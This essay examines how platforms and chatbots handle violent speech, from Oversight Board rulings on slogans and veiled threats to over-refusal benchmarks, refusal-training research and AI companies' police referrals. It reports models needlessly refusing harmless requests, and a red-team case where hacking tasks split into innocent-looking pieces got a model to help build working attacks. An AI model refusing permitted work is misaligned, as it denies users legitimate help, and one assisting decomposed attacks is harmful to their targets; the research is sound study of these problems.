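The Oversight Board decided that the post had not broken the rules. Linguists had confirmed that protesters use the slogan to criticise the regime, and Meta accepted that the author wasn't calling for anyone to attack Khamenei. But the Board refused to treat "death to" as harmless everywhere, and concluded that no universal rule about the phrase would work. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" is different, because Rushdie is the subject of a fatwa and someone had recently tried to kill him. So is "death to" a politician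 during the January 6 riot in Washington, since English speakers don't generally use the phrase as political rhetoric.

From 23 January 2023, Meta allowed the slogan in the context of the Iranian protests, and it began reversing strikes. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, the company attributed its earlier caution to "our limited ability to know someone's intent". It also agreed to apply exceptions more widely during protests, but did not plan to announce when each one would expire. Protesters therefore lose one of the main advantages of a written rule, which is being able to look up whether a slogan that was acceptable last month still is.

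The Board later counted posts containing the slogan. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports about 30% more of them on Instagram after the decision, and no statistically significant change on Facebook. The increase is consistent with a real change in enforcement, but this before-and-after comparison was made during a protest movement, so some of the increase may reflect how many people were posting the slogan.

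Meta fixed this error without investigating individual authors. It based an exception on one fact about Farsi, limited it to a particular place and period, and applied it to everyone. This kind of context takes little work per post, because one linguist's answer can apply to thousands of them. But the exception also covers anyone who chants the slogan and means it literally.

### Rhetoric, satire, quotation and in-group language

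Three years later, reviewers were still making similar mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers four posts from the summer of 2025 that Meta removed as threats and restored once the Board asked about them.

| Country | What the user wrote | How Meta later read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Eritrea's leader, "this Nazi Isaias", "should be eliminated" | He should leave office |
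| Pakistan | A prayer that God damn officials who sell jobs for bribes | Strong disdain |
| Ukraine | Politicians will be "judged and beaten harshly" for their actions | Criticism of their record |
| Italy | Artists who played football with a replica of Franco's head should repeat it with Mussolini's | An allusion to past violence, with no imminent risk |

Reviewers needed something different in each case. For the Pakistani post, they needed a better translation, since Meta's English version had God drowning "those bastards". Background on corruption in Balochistan would not have corrected that error. The Ethiopian comment also expressed hope for peace with Eritrea, and people in the region often discuss Isaias's possible removal from power. That makes the milder reading plausible, though "eliminated" is still an ominous word to use about a man the commenter had just called a Nazi.

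The Italian comment shows that a little context can be worse than none, because it can make satire look like a threat. The commenter added that Mussolini's admirers should go to Piazzale Loreto. A reader who doesn't know the name will see a travel suggestion. One who knows that partisans displayed Mussolini's corpse there in 1945 may see a death threat. One who has also looked at the photographs of the art event above the comment will probably see a grim joke.

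Matching software removes each new copy of banned material, as it did with the drill track, so it can multiply a mistake about satire. Robertson reports in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken* that the Board criticized Meta for removing a political cartoon about police violence in Colombia.

**Quotation** is often easier to recognise, because the evidence may be in the post itself. The Oversight Board's Khamenei decision cited two earlier cases. One post contained the phrase "kill the Indian" and opposed the violence it named. The other quoted a poem with the words "kill a fascist" to draw attention to a cycle of violence. Anyone who read the whole of either post could have recognised its purpose, and a model that processes more than one sentence could have detected it too.

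**News reporting** is harder to judge when the person sharing the material adds nothing to it. During communal violence in the Indian state of Odisha, a user shared a video of an earlier incident of incitement without indicating whether they meant to report it, condemn it or encourage more. In the Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), both the majority and the minority supported removal. The majority relied on the continuing violence and the likelihood that the video would add to it. The minority stressed that nothing in the post indicated that an exception applied, while other people were sharing similar material to incite violence. The context counted against this post, but the same video might deserve to stay up if it came with a journalist's commentary or was shared in a calmer period.

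The meaning of **in-group language** depends mainly on who is speaking. A gay man may greet his friends with a word that strangers once shouted at him. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024) describes research by Rebecca Dorn of the University of Southern California, who found that language models used for moderation misinterpret queer people's language. Knowing that the speaker is gay would help a model understand the greeting, but the platform would first have to record or guess his sexuality.

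### Threats that stay up

In June 2025 a Facebook user posted a photograph of the National Library of Kosovo under construction. In the comments, another user tagged an opponent and called for a "good ethnic cleanse, as Milošević started", referring to the former Serbian president. He then wrote that Milošević had been "too soft" and that a "full ethnic cleanse" was the only way. In a third comment he predicted that Kosovo would be Serbian again and warned that NATO "wouldn't always be there for you".

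*Comments Calling for Ethnic Cleaning* (Oversight Board, 2025) reports that Meta left all three comments up until their target appealed to the Board, when specialist staff read the whole conversation and removed them. Reviewers working at scale had not considered the thread as a whole. That explains the error over the third comment, which could be a forecast about foreign policy on its own and becomes a veiled threat only when read after the other two. It hardly explains the error over the second, which called for a "full ethnic cleanse" and was violent by any standard, so reviewers failed to apply the rule to plain words.

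Meta's written rule covered those words. In January 2025 the company loosened its separate rules on hate speech and announced that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, but it kept its ban on threats that could lead to death or serious injury. The rule, as the Board quoted it that December, defines threats to include calls for action, conditional statements and even "expressions of hope". But Meta also says it aims to spare casual statements. A reviewer could have used the definition to remove the mistranslated prayer from Pakistan as a hope for violence, or the stated aim to leave it up. Meta was still working on the Board's 2023 recommendation to explain publicly when it permits "death to" statements.

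Waiting for reports puts more of the work on targets, who often know the context best, and this can go badly. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently disable an account over severe threats against a journalist, but raised serious questions about how effectively the company responds to such threats. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, the journalist had to use her connections inside Meta to get anyone to review the posts. The problem was that she had trouble reaching reviewers to explain the danger, not that they lacked some obscure fact about the region or its slang.

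### Who bears the false positives

Mistakes about words also affect some of the people those words describe more than others. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five systems: Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Google, Llama Guard 2 (Meta's guard model), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with a moderation prompt Anthropic had published. They used 543,859 comments and other short texts labelled by human raters, and 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or its television equivalent, or milder.

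The researchers tagged texts about nine groups and divided the false positive rate for each group by the overall rate. A result of 2 means that a system wrongly flags texts about that group twice as often as it does overall. An earlier version of the study, by Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), gives the counts behind these ratios, so the rates themselves can be calculated. The table shows the share of acceptable short texts that each system wrongly flagged. It leaves out men and women because the team later improved how it identified texts about them.

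| Texts about | OpenAI | Llama Guard 2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (overall rate) | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Non-Christian religions | 44% | 41% | 56% |
| Christians | 25% | 14% | 29% |
| White people | 41% | 47% | 61% |
| Non-white people | 27% | 46% | 39% |
| LGBT people | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| Straight people | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Disabled people | 14% | 13% | 29% |

Texts about non-Christian religions and texts about white people fared badly in all three systems, so minorities were not the only groups affected. Of the five systems, Perspective, which returns scores instead of flags, had the most even results across groups. Its worst result was for texts about LGBT people, which had a typical score 1.58 times the overall one.

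These rates probably overstate the systems' mistakes. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives on short texts and found that 42 concerned politics and 23 contained bias against a named group. A reader could reasonably think the original labellers were too lenient about some of those. Claude was also instructed to block harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories, which the labels did not cover, so some of its apparent errors may be correct under that instruction.

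The systems made fewer errors on the longer texts, with overall error rates of 3% for OpenAI, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Claude. But Claude still blocked about a quarter of the acceptable longer texts about men. Most of the summaries the researchers read that OpenAI, Claude and Google had wrongly flagged described violence, such as a shooting in a film that 13-year-olds may watch.

More context would fix only some of these errors. In one set of very short test phrases, only the name of the group varied. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only 79 of 7,400 phrases about LGBT people, but that was 3.59 times its overall rate. For most other groups it flagged none, apparently because OpenAI had trained it on similar phrases. When a classifier has learned to associate a word with abuse, better training data can remove the association without any information about the speaker.

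### Experiments that add context

The Board's cases can't show how often context matters, because each one reached the Board through a dispute. In 2020 John Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried to measure this with ordinary comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They compared the labels people gave each comment with and without seeing the comment it answered. In one test, about 5% of the comments received the opposite label. Giving classifiers the earlier comment did not consistently improve their performance.

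Context can matter and still barely improve a classifier's overall accuracy if few comments need it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments need context. A classifier that receives the thread corrects 20 of these 50, but it misjudges about 2% of the other 950 because of irrelevant remarks in the thread, which adds 19 mistakes. The net gain is one comment. Now suppose the 1,000 are posts whose authors have appealed, and half of them need context. At the same rates, the classifier corrects 200 errors and makes 10 new ones, for a net gain of 190. The same classifier gains more here because a larger share of the posts need context.

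*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, was designed to make context matter. It used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and couples, each with two alternative backstories, one that put a chosen character in a better light and one that put the same character in a worse light. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or controlling. The study uses "violent communication" to mean hurtful talk, such as blaming and making demands, so the study bears on threats only by analogy.

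The researchers recruited 91 people to judge 120 of the conversations. Each person saw only favourable backstories or only unfavourable ones. The unfavourable ones lowered sympathy for the character by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect, and made the character seem a more problematic communicator by 0.55. Although the backstories were written to change people's minds, they moved judgments of the character's individual messages by only 0.23, much less than judgments of the character.

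Shen and colleagues then asked three language models to rate how problematic each message was. The models received the message alone, the message with its conversation, or the message with its conversation and the backstory. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well each model's ratings matched those of people who had read the same backstory.

| Model | Backstory | Message only | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
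|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favourable | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | Unfavourable | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 | Favourable | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 | Unfavourable | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Favourable | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unfavourable | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Seeing the conversation helped every model, by between 1 and 9 points. This is more encouraging than the 2020 result, perhaps because language models handle conversation better than older classifiers and because many of these conversations were quarrels. Favourable backstories brought no significant improvement, while unfavourable ones helped GPT-4o but made Llama 4 and Gemini perform worse than they did with the message alone.

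In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, both models rated messages with unfavourable backstories as *more* problematic than people did. A character's past seems to have made the models rate everything the character said more harshly. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that a troubled history may have made the models more lenient towards harsh words. Newer models may do better, but a company would need to test this before giving a classifier someone's history.

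Another approach is to collect what readers think a sentence implies. Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, gathered 9,851 interpretations of 2,018 sentences from a Reddit debating forum. A standard toxicity tool found hostility in some interpretations that it had missed in the original sentences, which suggests a way to catch veiled abuse. But interpretations can also add hostility that the original lacked. One Reddit user complained that South Africa's governing party had put Marxist policies first. One reader thought the user was defending apartheid, while another saw only a remark about social and economic policy. A moderation system that scored the first reader's interpretation would be judging the user on a view they may not hold.

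### The price of more context

Reading the rest of a post or a public thread barely intrudes on anyone's privacy. An account's history is more sensitive, and the history of a relationship is more sensitive still. Shen and colleagues used invented conversations partly because real quarrels between people who are close are too private to collect. For the text about the dishes, the most useful fact is that the sender once threw a plate. A platform would have a record of that only if somebody had typed it into a message, and the company would have to search private conversations to find it.

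Checking context also takes time. Suppose reviewers check a million posts a day. At 30 seconds each, they would need about 8,300 hours. If they spent three minutes on every post to read the thread and look up unfamiliar references, they would need 50,000 hours. If they spent three minutes on only 5% of posts and 30 seconds on the rest, they would need about 10,400 hours, a quarter more than for the quick review. Software can read a thread faster, but an unfamiliar slogan may still have to wait for someone who knows the language. The person who posted the Khamenei cartoon waited about a month, and a threat that stays up that long has already frightened its target.

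Context also introduces new errors. Reviewers may trust a bad translation, judge a message by its author's reputation, or believe someone who passes off a threat as a quotation.

All this favours using context to judge disputed posts, provided the company can find them. A text-only classifier would probably miss "NATO wouldn't always be there for you". Reports and appeals are better signals because they come from people with information the classifier lacks. In 2023 Meta began ranking appeals and automatically restoring posts that its software classified, with high confidence, as wrongly removed. That might help the next Iranian protester whose post is wrongly removed, but not the target of a veiled threat, who is complaining about a post that reviewers left up.

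Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of this has reduced errors. After overturning Meta's decision to leave up a post targeting a human rights defender in Peru, the Oversight Board asked for a yearly assessment of how accurately the company handles veiled threats, covering both missed threats against such defenders and wrongly removed political speech. Meta replied that measuring accuracy was "challenging" because the right answer may depend on regional or historical context. It has given the Board a confidential summary of its accuracy in enforcing the violence and incitement rule, but not the underlying data. It has not published error rates by country and language, which the Board had asked it to do.

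## Model refusals of harmless requests about violence

Unlike a moderator, who judges words that somebody has already posted, a chatbot has to decide whether to write the words at all. Nobody in the conversation can be frightened by the answer, so the audience that matters is anyone the user later shares it with.

Imagine four users:

- A novelist wants a ransom note for a kidnapper in her book.
- A woman has received a message in a language she can't read, and asks for a translation. It is a death threat.
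- A builder wants a firm letter telling a customer to pay an overdue bill within 14 days or face a lawsuit.
- A man wants a note that will frighten Dave next door into getting rid of his dog.

A filter that scored the literal content of the four answers would rank them in almost the reverse order of harm. The ransom note and the translation are full of violence, but both requests are harmless. The note to Dave might say only "I know what time you leave for work", which is threatening without any violent words. The builder's letter threatens the customer in the everyday sense, but only with something the law allows. If he added that he would break the customer's windows, he would be threatening a crime.

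The harm a threatening text can do depends largely on who will read it. When a novelist asks a model to write a kidnapper's threat, the novel's readers will know that the kidnapper is invented. When a woman asks for a translation of a threat she has received, she is the target, and she needs to understand the message to decide whether to call the police. Somebody who wanted to threaten a person abroad could also ask for a translation, but he would usually want it in the target's language, while a victim usually wants it in her own. The language requested is a clue to intent but doesn't prove it, since a victim may need a version for the local police. If the model refuses, the novelist has to spend ten minutes writing the threat, but the woman could be left in danger.

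### How often models refuse

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. XSTest, an early set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. It includes the unsafe prompts because a model could avoid every over-refusal by answering everything. In one test in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal wrongly refused 23 of the safe prompts (9.2%) and failed to refuse 48 of the unsafe ones (24%).

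OR-Bench (2024) is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that language models wrote and checked. Researchers often use a hard subset of 1,319. *DDOR* (2026) reports that OR-Bench's filtering method kept 28% of harmful prompts as "safe". The harmful share of the benchmark itself could be much lower. If 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts were harmful, the filter would keep about 28 of them and about 830 harmless ones, so roughly 3% of the result would be harmful. Even so, some refusals that count as errors on OR-Bench are probably correct.

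For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent these and other prompts to six commercial models in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a set of harmful ones.

| Share of prompts refused | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
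|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked prompts | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest is nearly solved, as three of the models each wrote a refusal to just one of its 250 safe prompts. The newer sets are still difficult, but not every refusal on them comes from the model being tested. A guard model blocked the prompt in nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench's hard set. The HarmBench column doesn't show how many dangerous answers the models gave, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving useful help.

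Companies' own tests give much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages. The model refused none of them when developers used it without added instructions, and 0.34% in the company's consumer app. On the same test, Opus 5 refused 0.09% without added instructions, whereas Jordan found a rate of 6.2% on OR-Bench's hard set. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Anthropic also ran its test without the extra safeguards it uses in practice.

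With the app's added instructions, Fable 5.1 handles 99.53% of harmful requests without helping the user do harm, up from 94.67%, but it also refuses 0.34% of harmless requests. If one in 100 sensitive requests is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 337 needless refusals. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on what the 49 answers would have contained.

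Other models show the same trade-off. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Jordan's six models rank in almost the same order on OR-Bench's hard set as on HarmBench, counting only the refusals the models wrote themselves. Refusals also vary by subject. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

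### Why models refuse harmless requests

To teach a model to refuse, developers train it on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", then explains what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that the stock sentence was causing problems. They took four open models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained copies of each on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, varying only the form of the refusals. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta; AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

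| What the training refusals contained | XSTest safe prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

With the stock sentence, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Without it, the model explained how to blow up a balloon but still refused to explain how to blow up a house. Removing the sentence also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6%. On four tests that disguise harmful requests, compliance was about the same without the sentence (20%) as with it (21%).

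Kim and Kim then tested whether the model ties the stock sentence to particular words. They chose a word such as "shoot" and added the sentence only to refusals of requests containing it, about 51 of the 256. The resulting model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions about shooting, compared with 44 for the model trained on explanations alone. For "kill", the number fell from 41 to 38, too small a drop to mean much by itself. For "money", it fell from 30 to 18, but it also fell to 21 whenever they chose a different word, so most of that drop must have another cause.

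A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts, even if the opening has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%. The model probably learns to produce the familiar opening whenever a prompt looks risky, and then continues with the lecture that always followed it in training.

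Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. They also added one irrelevant alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all eight models had answered, and the refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 points.

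Alarming words seem to take effect late. Just before a model begins its answer, different alarming words shift its internal state in much the same direction. The researchers found that adding this shift artificially made refusals more common and subtracting it made them rarer. Some of the models' caution about truly harmful requests also depends on wording, so oversensitivity to words doesn't reliably make a model safe.

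*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to refuse a harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse other requests, roughly in proportion to how similar they are to it in the model's internal calculations. Suppose training on "How do I kill my neighbour?" raises the chance of refusing that question by 10 percentage points. If the model treats "How do I kill a Python process?" as 80% similar, the chance of refusing it rises by about 8 points. If it treats a question about baking bread as 10% similar, the chance of refusing that rises by about 1 point.

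Their remedy is to reduce the similarity before ordinary safety training begins. They give the model 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 truly harmful ones, and adjust its middle layers so that prompts of the same kind move closer together and prompts of different kinds move apart. This raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that LLaMA-3-8B answered from 59% to 85%. Including the harmless prompts in ordinary safety training instead left the share at 59%.

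The gain came with a drop in the share of safe responses to harmful requests, from 93% to 91%, and a drop of between 2 and 6 points in scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The measured gain may also be imprecise, because Lu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In Jordan's tests, such a search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with an apology and then answered.

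All three studies used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they show what can cause over-refusal but not necessarily what causes it in Claude or ChatGPT. Better training of this kind can stop a model from confusing a balloon with a house, but it can't settle what to do about the ransom note, because a novelist and a kidnapper can type the same words.

### Inferring the user's intent

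One way to decide whether to refuse a request is to judge the user. OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Its newer models still consider who is asking. For users flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse more readily and to be careful about a wider range of dual-use requests, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends.

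Intent settles the case of the note to Dave, because the man has said what he wants it for. Intent is less useful for judging the ransom note, because users can lie about their purposes as easily as people who post threats can. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user wanted. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user called the request an academic or historical exercise.

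Some statements of purpose are more believable than others. Anyone can claim to be writing a novel, but few people would falsely say they want to frighten a neighbour, except as a joke. A model can therefore give more weight to an admission of harmful intent than to a claim of harmless intent. It can also ask what the request is for, which a novelist can answer in seconds, and follow up with a question about the plot, since a convincing answer is harder to fake than the initial claim.

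Flagging users so that the chatbot answers them more cautiously is harder to defend. A crime writer who describes kidnappings all week may look more dangerous than a man who asks for one threatening note. If the company doesn't tell her about the flag, she can't contest it, and she may conclude that the chatbot is bad at fiction. The company could argue that giving her more cautious answers is far milder than closing her account. That argument is fair if the flag affects only instructions that could help someone carry out an attack, but not if it also prevents her from using the chatbot to write villains.

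### Judging the answer instead

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shifted its focus from the user's intent to the content of the answer, using a method it calls safe completions. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within limits on what an answer may contain, so the model no longer has to judge whether each user is well-meaning or malicious. Someone who asks how a 1970s terrorist group built its bombs can learn about the group's aims, its targets and how the police caught it, but won't get instructions for making the bombs, whatever their reason for asking. OpenAI took the same approach in October 2026, when it announced limits on detail about past mass attacks.

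OpenAI reported that safe completions made its models both safer and more helpful, especially with dual-use requests. The method suits those requests because a model can give a harmless summary of a dangerous recipe, which it usually can't do with a threat. A vaguer version of the note to Dave may be just as frightening, and "I know what time you leave for work" would pass any check that considered the answer alone. Such a check could also block the translation because it is a death threat, even though the woman should have it.

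Checking the request and the answer together avoids both mistakes, but it relies on what the user seems to intend, which the method was supposed to make less important. For threats, its main advantage may be that it makes the model more likely to offer useful help. For example, the man's problem is a barking dog, so the chatbot can write Dave a polite letter about it.

Partial answers can also give away too much. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit part of a harmful request but then give closely related practical details. In one test it declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs, with targeted violence contributing a smaller share. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Refusing the injection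 request entirely would have revealed nothing, but it might have left someone injecting less safely.

### One policy for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document that describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context. Since many people send similar messages, the model should choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer can do little damage or helps the other senders a lot.

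The constitution doesn't give a formula, but the reasoning can be put as a sum. Of 1,000 people who send the same message, suppose *m* mean harm. Answering is the better policy if

(1,000 − *m*) × B > *m* × H

where B is the average benefit of the answer to each of the other senders, and H is the harm that the answer adds, on average, for each sender who means harm. "Adds" is important. Suppose frightening a real family with a ransom note does 500 units of harm, and a chatbot's help raises the chance that an ill-meaning user sends one from 60% to 62%. He could have written it himself, so H is only 2% of 500, or 10. The figures below are invented too.

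| Request | Senders who mean harm (*m*) | Benefit to each other sender (B) | Added harm per ill-meaning sender (H) | Total benefit | Total added harm | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain's ransom note | 5 | 1 | 10 | 995 | 50 | Answer |
| Translation of a threat | 50 | 50 | 10 | 47,500 | 500 | Answer |
| Legal demand letter | 20 | 20 | 10 | 19,600 | 200 | Answer |
| Note to frighten Dave | 900 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9,000 | Refuse |
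| Instructions for a bomb | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 999 | 10,000 | Refuse |

The ransom note and the note to Dave have the same benefit and added harm, so they get different answers only because different people send the requests. For both, refusing becomes the better policy when 91 of the 1,000 senders mean harm. The translation is so useful to people who have received threats that it would be worth providing until 834 of the 1,000 meant harm. For the bomb, one ill-meaning sender justifies refusing everybody. If an attack would do a million units of harm, answering would be the better policy only if the instructions raised that sender's chance of carrying one out by less than 0.1%.

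The decision also changes if the answer is more dangerous. With five ill-meaning senders, the ransom note is no longer worth writing if it adds more than 199 units of harm for each of them. A note that included a real family's address and their children's school might do that. A request for those details would also be less likely to come from a novelist, who doesn't need a real address.

This calculation, like the formula in *Dennis* that multiplied the gravity of a harm by its probability, depends on numbers that nobody knows. The company is better placed than the judges were because it can study thousands of similar requests, but it rarely learns what users did with the answers. Many decisions don't need exact figures. Answering the ransom note request would still be right if the total harm were almost 20 times the estimate. The method is least reliable near the point where the decision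 flips, and a small change in an invented number shouldn't decide those cases.

More people who mean harm will say "it's for my novel" if that reliably gets them a ransom note. In the example, their number would have to rise from five to 91 before the policy became a mistake, and they would gain little from a note they could have written themselves. The trick is much more worrying when the answer gives them something they lack, such as instructions for a weapon.

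Honest users may object that the policy punishes them for what strangers might do. A historian who wants to know exactly how a bomb worked has done nothing wrong, and a refusal treats her like the one person in 1,000 who would build it. Unless the chatbot can tell the two apart, it can't give her instructions for building the bomb while withholding them from the would-be builder. It can still help her by judging its answer as well as her request, and leaving out only those instructions. It can also use context that doesn't depend on her word, such as her access to a service that admits only verified researchers.

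A request may also look harmless because it is only part of a plan. Outside testers working with Anthropic split forbidden hacking tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with them. Four of ten such sessions eventually produced a working attack, though only with help from a weaker model. A man who wants to threaten a neighbour could similarly ask a chatbot when people usually walk their dogs, then later ask it to write an anonymous note. Each request may pass if the chatbot judges only the latest message. Judging the whole conversation requires it to consider who would plausibly have sent all of those messages, a group with far fewer people who have a harmless purpose, such as writing a novel.

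## Violent statements to chatbots and reports to the police

If the man who wants to get rid of Dave's dog types "I'm going to kill Dave" to a chatbot, Dave isn't frightened, so the man hasn't done the harm that threat law deals with. But he may mean it. A company that finds the message has to choose between judging what he said, as a moderator would, and predicting what he will do.

### Making a threat and posing one

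Threat assessment means identifying people who are preparing an attack and stopping them. The police officers and psychologists who do it distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by announcing violence, and poses one by preparing for it, for example by getting a weapon or learning the target's routine. Many people who make threats never pose one, and some attackers make no threat beforehand because a warning would give the target time to hide.

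In May 2022, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the sheriff's office in Lee County, Florida, arrested a ten-year-old boy over a text message about a mass shooting at his school. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said the boy had "made a fake threat" (WINK News, *Arrest made after school shooting threat at Patriot Elementary in Cape Coral*, 2022). If the sheriff was right, the boy posed no danger even though he had made a threat, and the arrest punished his words without preventing a shooting.

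A conversation with a chatbot can be better evidence of danger than a threatening letter, because someone typing in private has no one to frighten and so has less reason to exaggerate. But people also use chatbots to vent, draft thrillers and test the software's limits. Violent language alone doesn't distinguish them from a person with a plan, so reviewers have to look for signs of preparation.

### Tumbler Ridge

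On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed five students and an educator at her former secondary school in the town, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She injured another 27 people and then apparently shot herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" (quoted in Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account and did not report it.

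Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. Both claims could be true if most of the planning came after the ban.

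The attack happened more than seven months after OpenAI's decision, so it may not have been imminent at the time. In the law of incitement, imminence matters because it leaves nobody time to answer the speaker. That reason doesn't apply to predicting violence, since a later attack can kill as many people as an immediate one. A better reason to require imminence is that distant attacks are harder to predict, because the planner has more time to lose interest and other people have more time to notice the plan.

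O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. That decision is easier to make when the outcome is already known. In her letter, she didn't estimate how many other accounts the same criteria would send to the police, or how many of those users would never have hurt anyone.

Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026 for the company's failure to alert police. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued Altman and OpenAI, claiming that the company could have prevented the attack.

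### Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, started telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. His 21-year-old girlfriend had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide, investigators said in a *USA Today* report summarised in the iFeng news article *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym, and shooting her and then himself if she would not take him back.

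In May, OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague emotional venting. The file did not include ChatGPT's replies, which is a serious gap because they could show whether he was answering leading questions or taking part in a story the chatbot had helped write.

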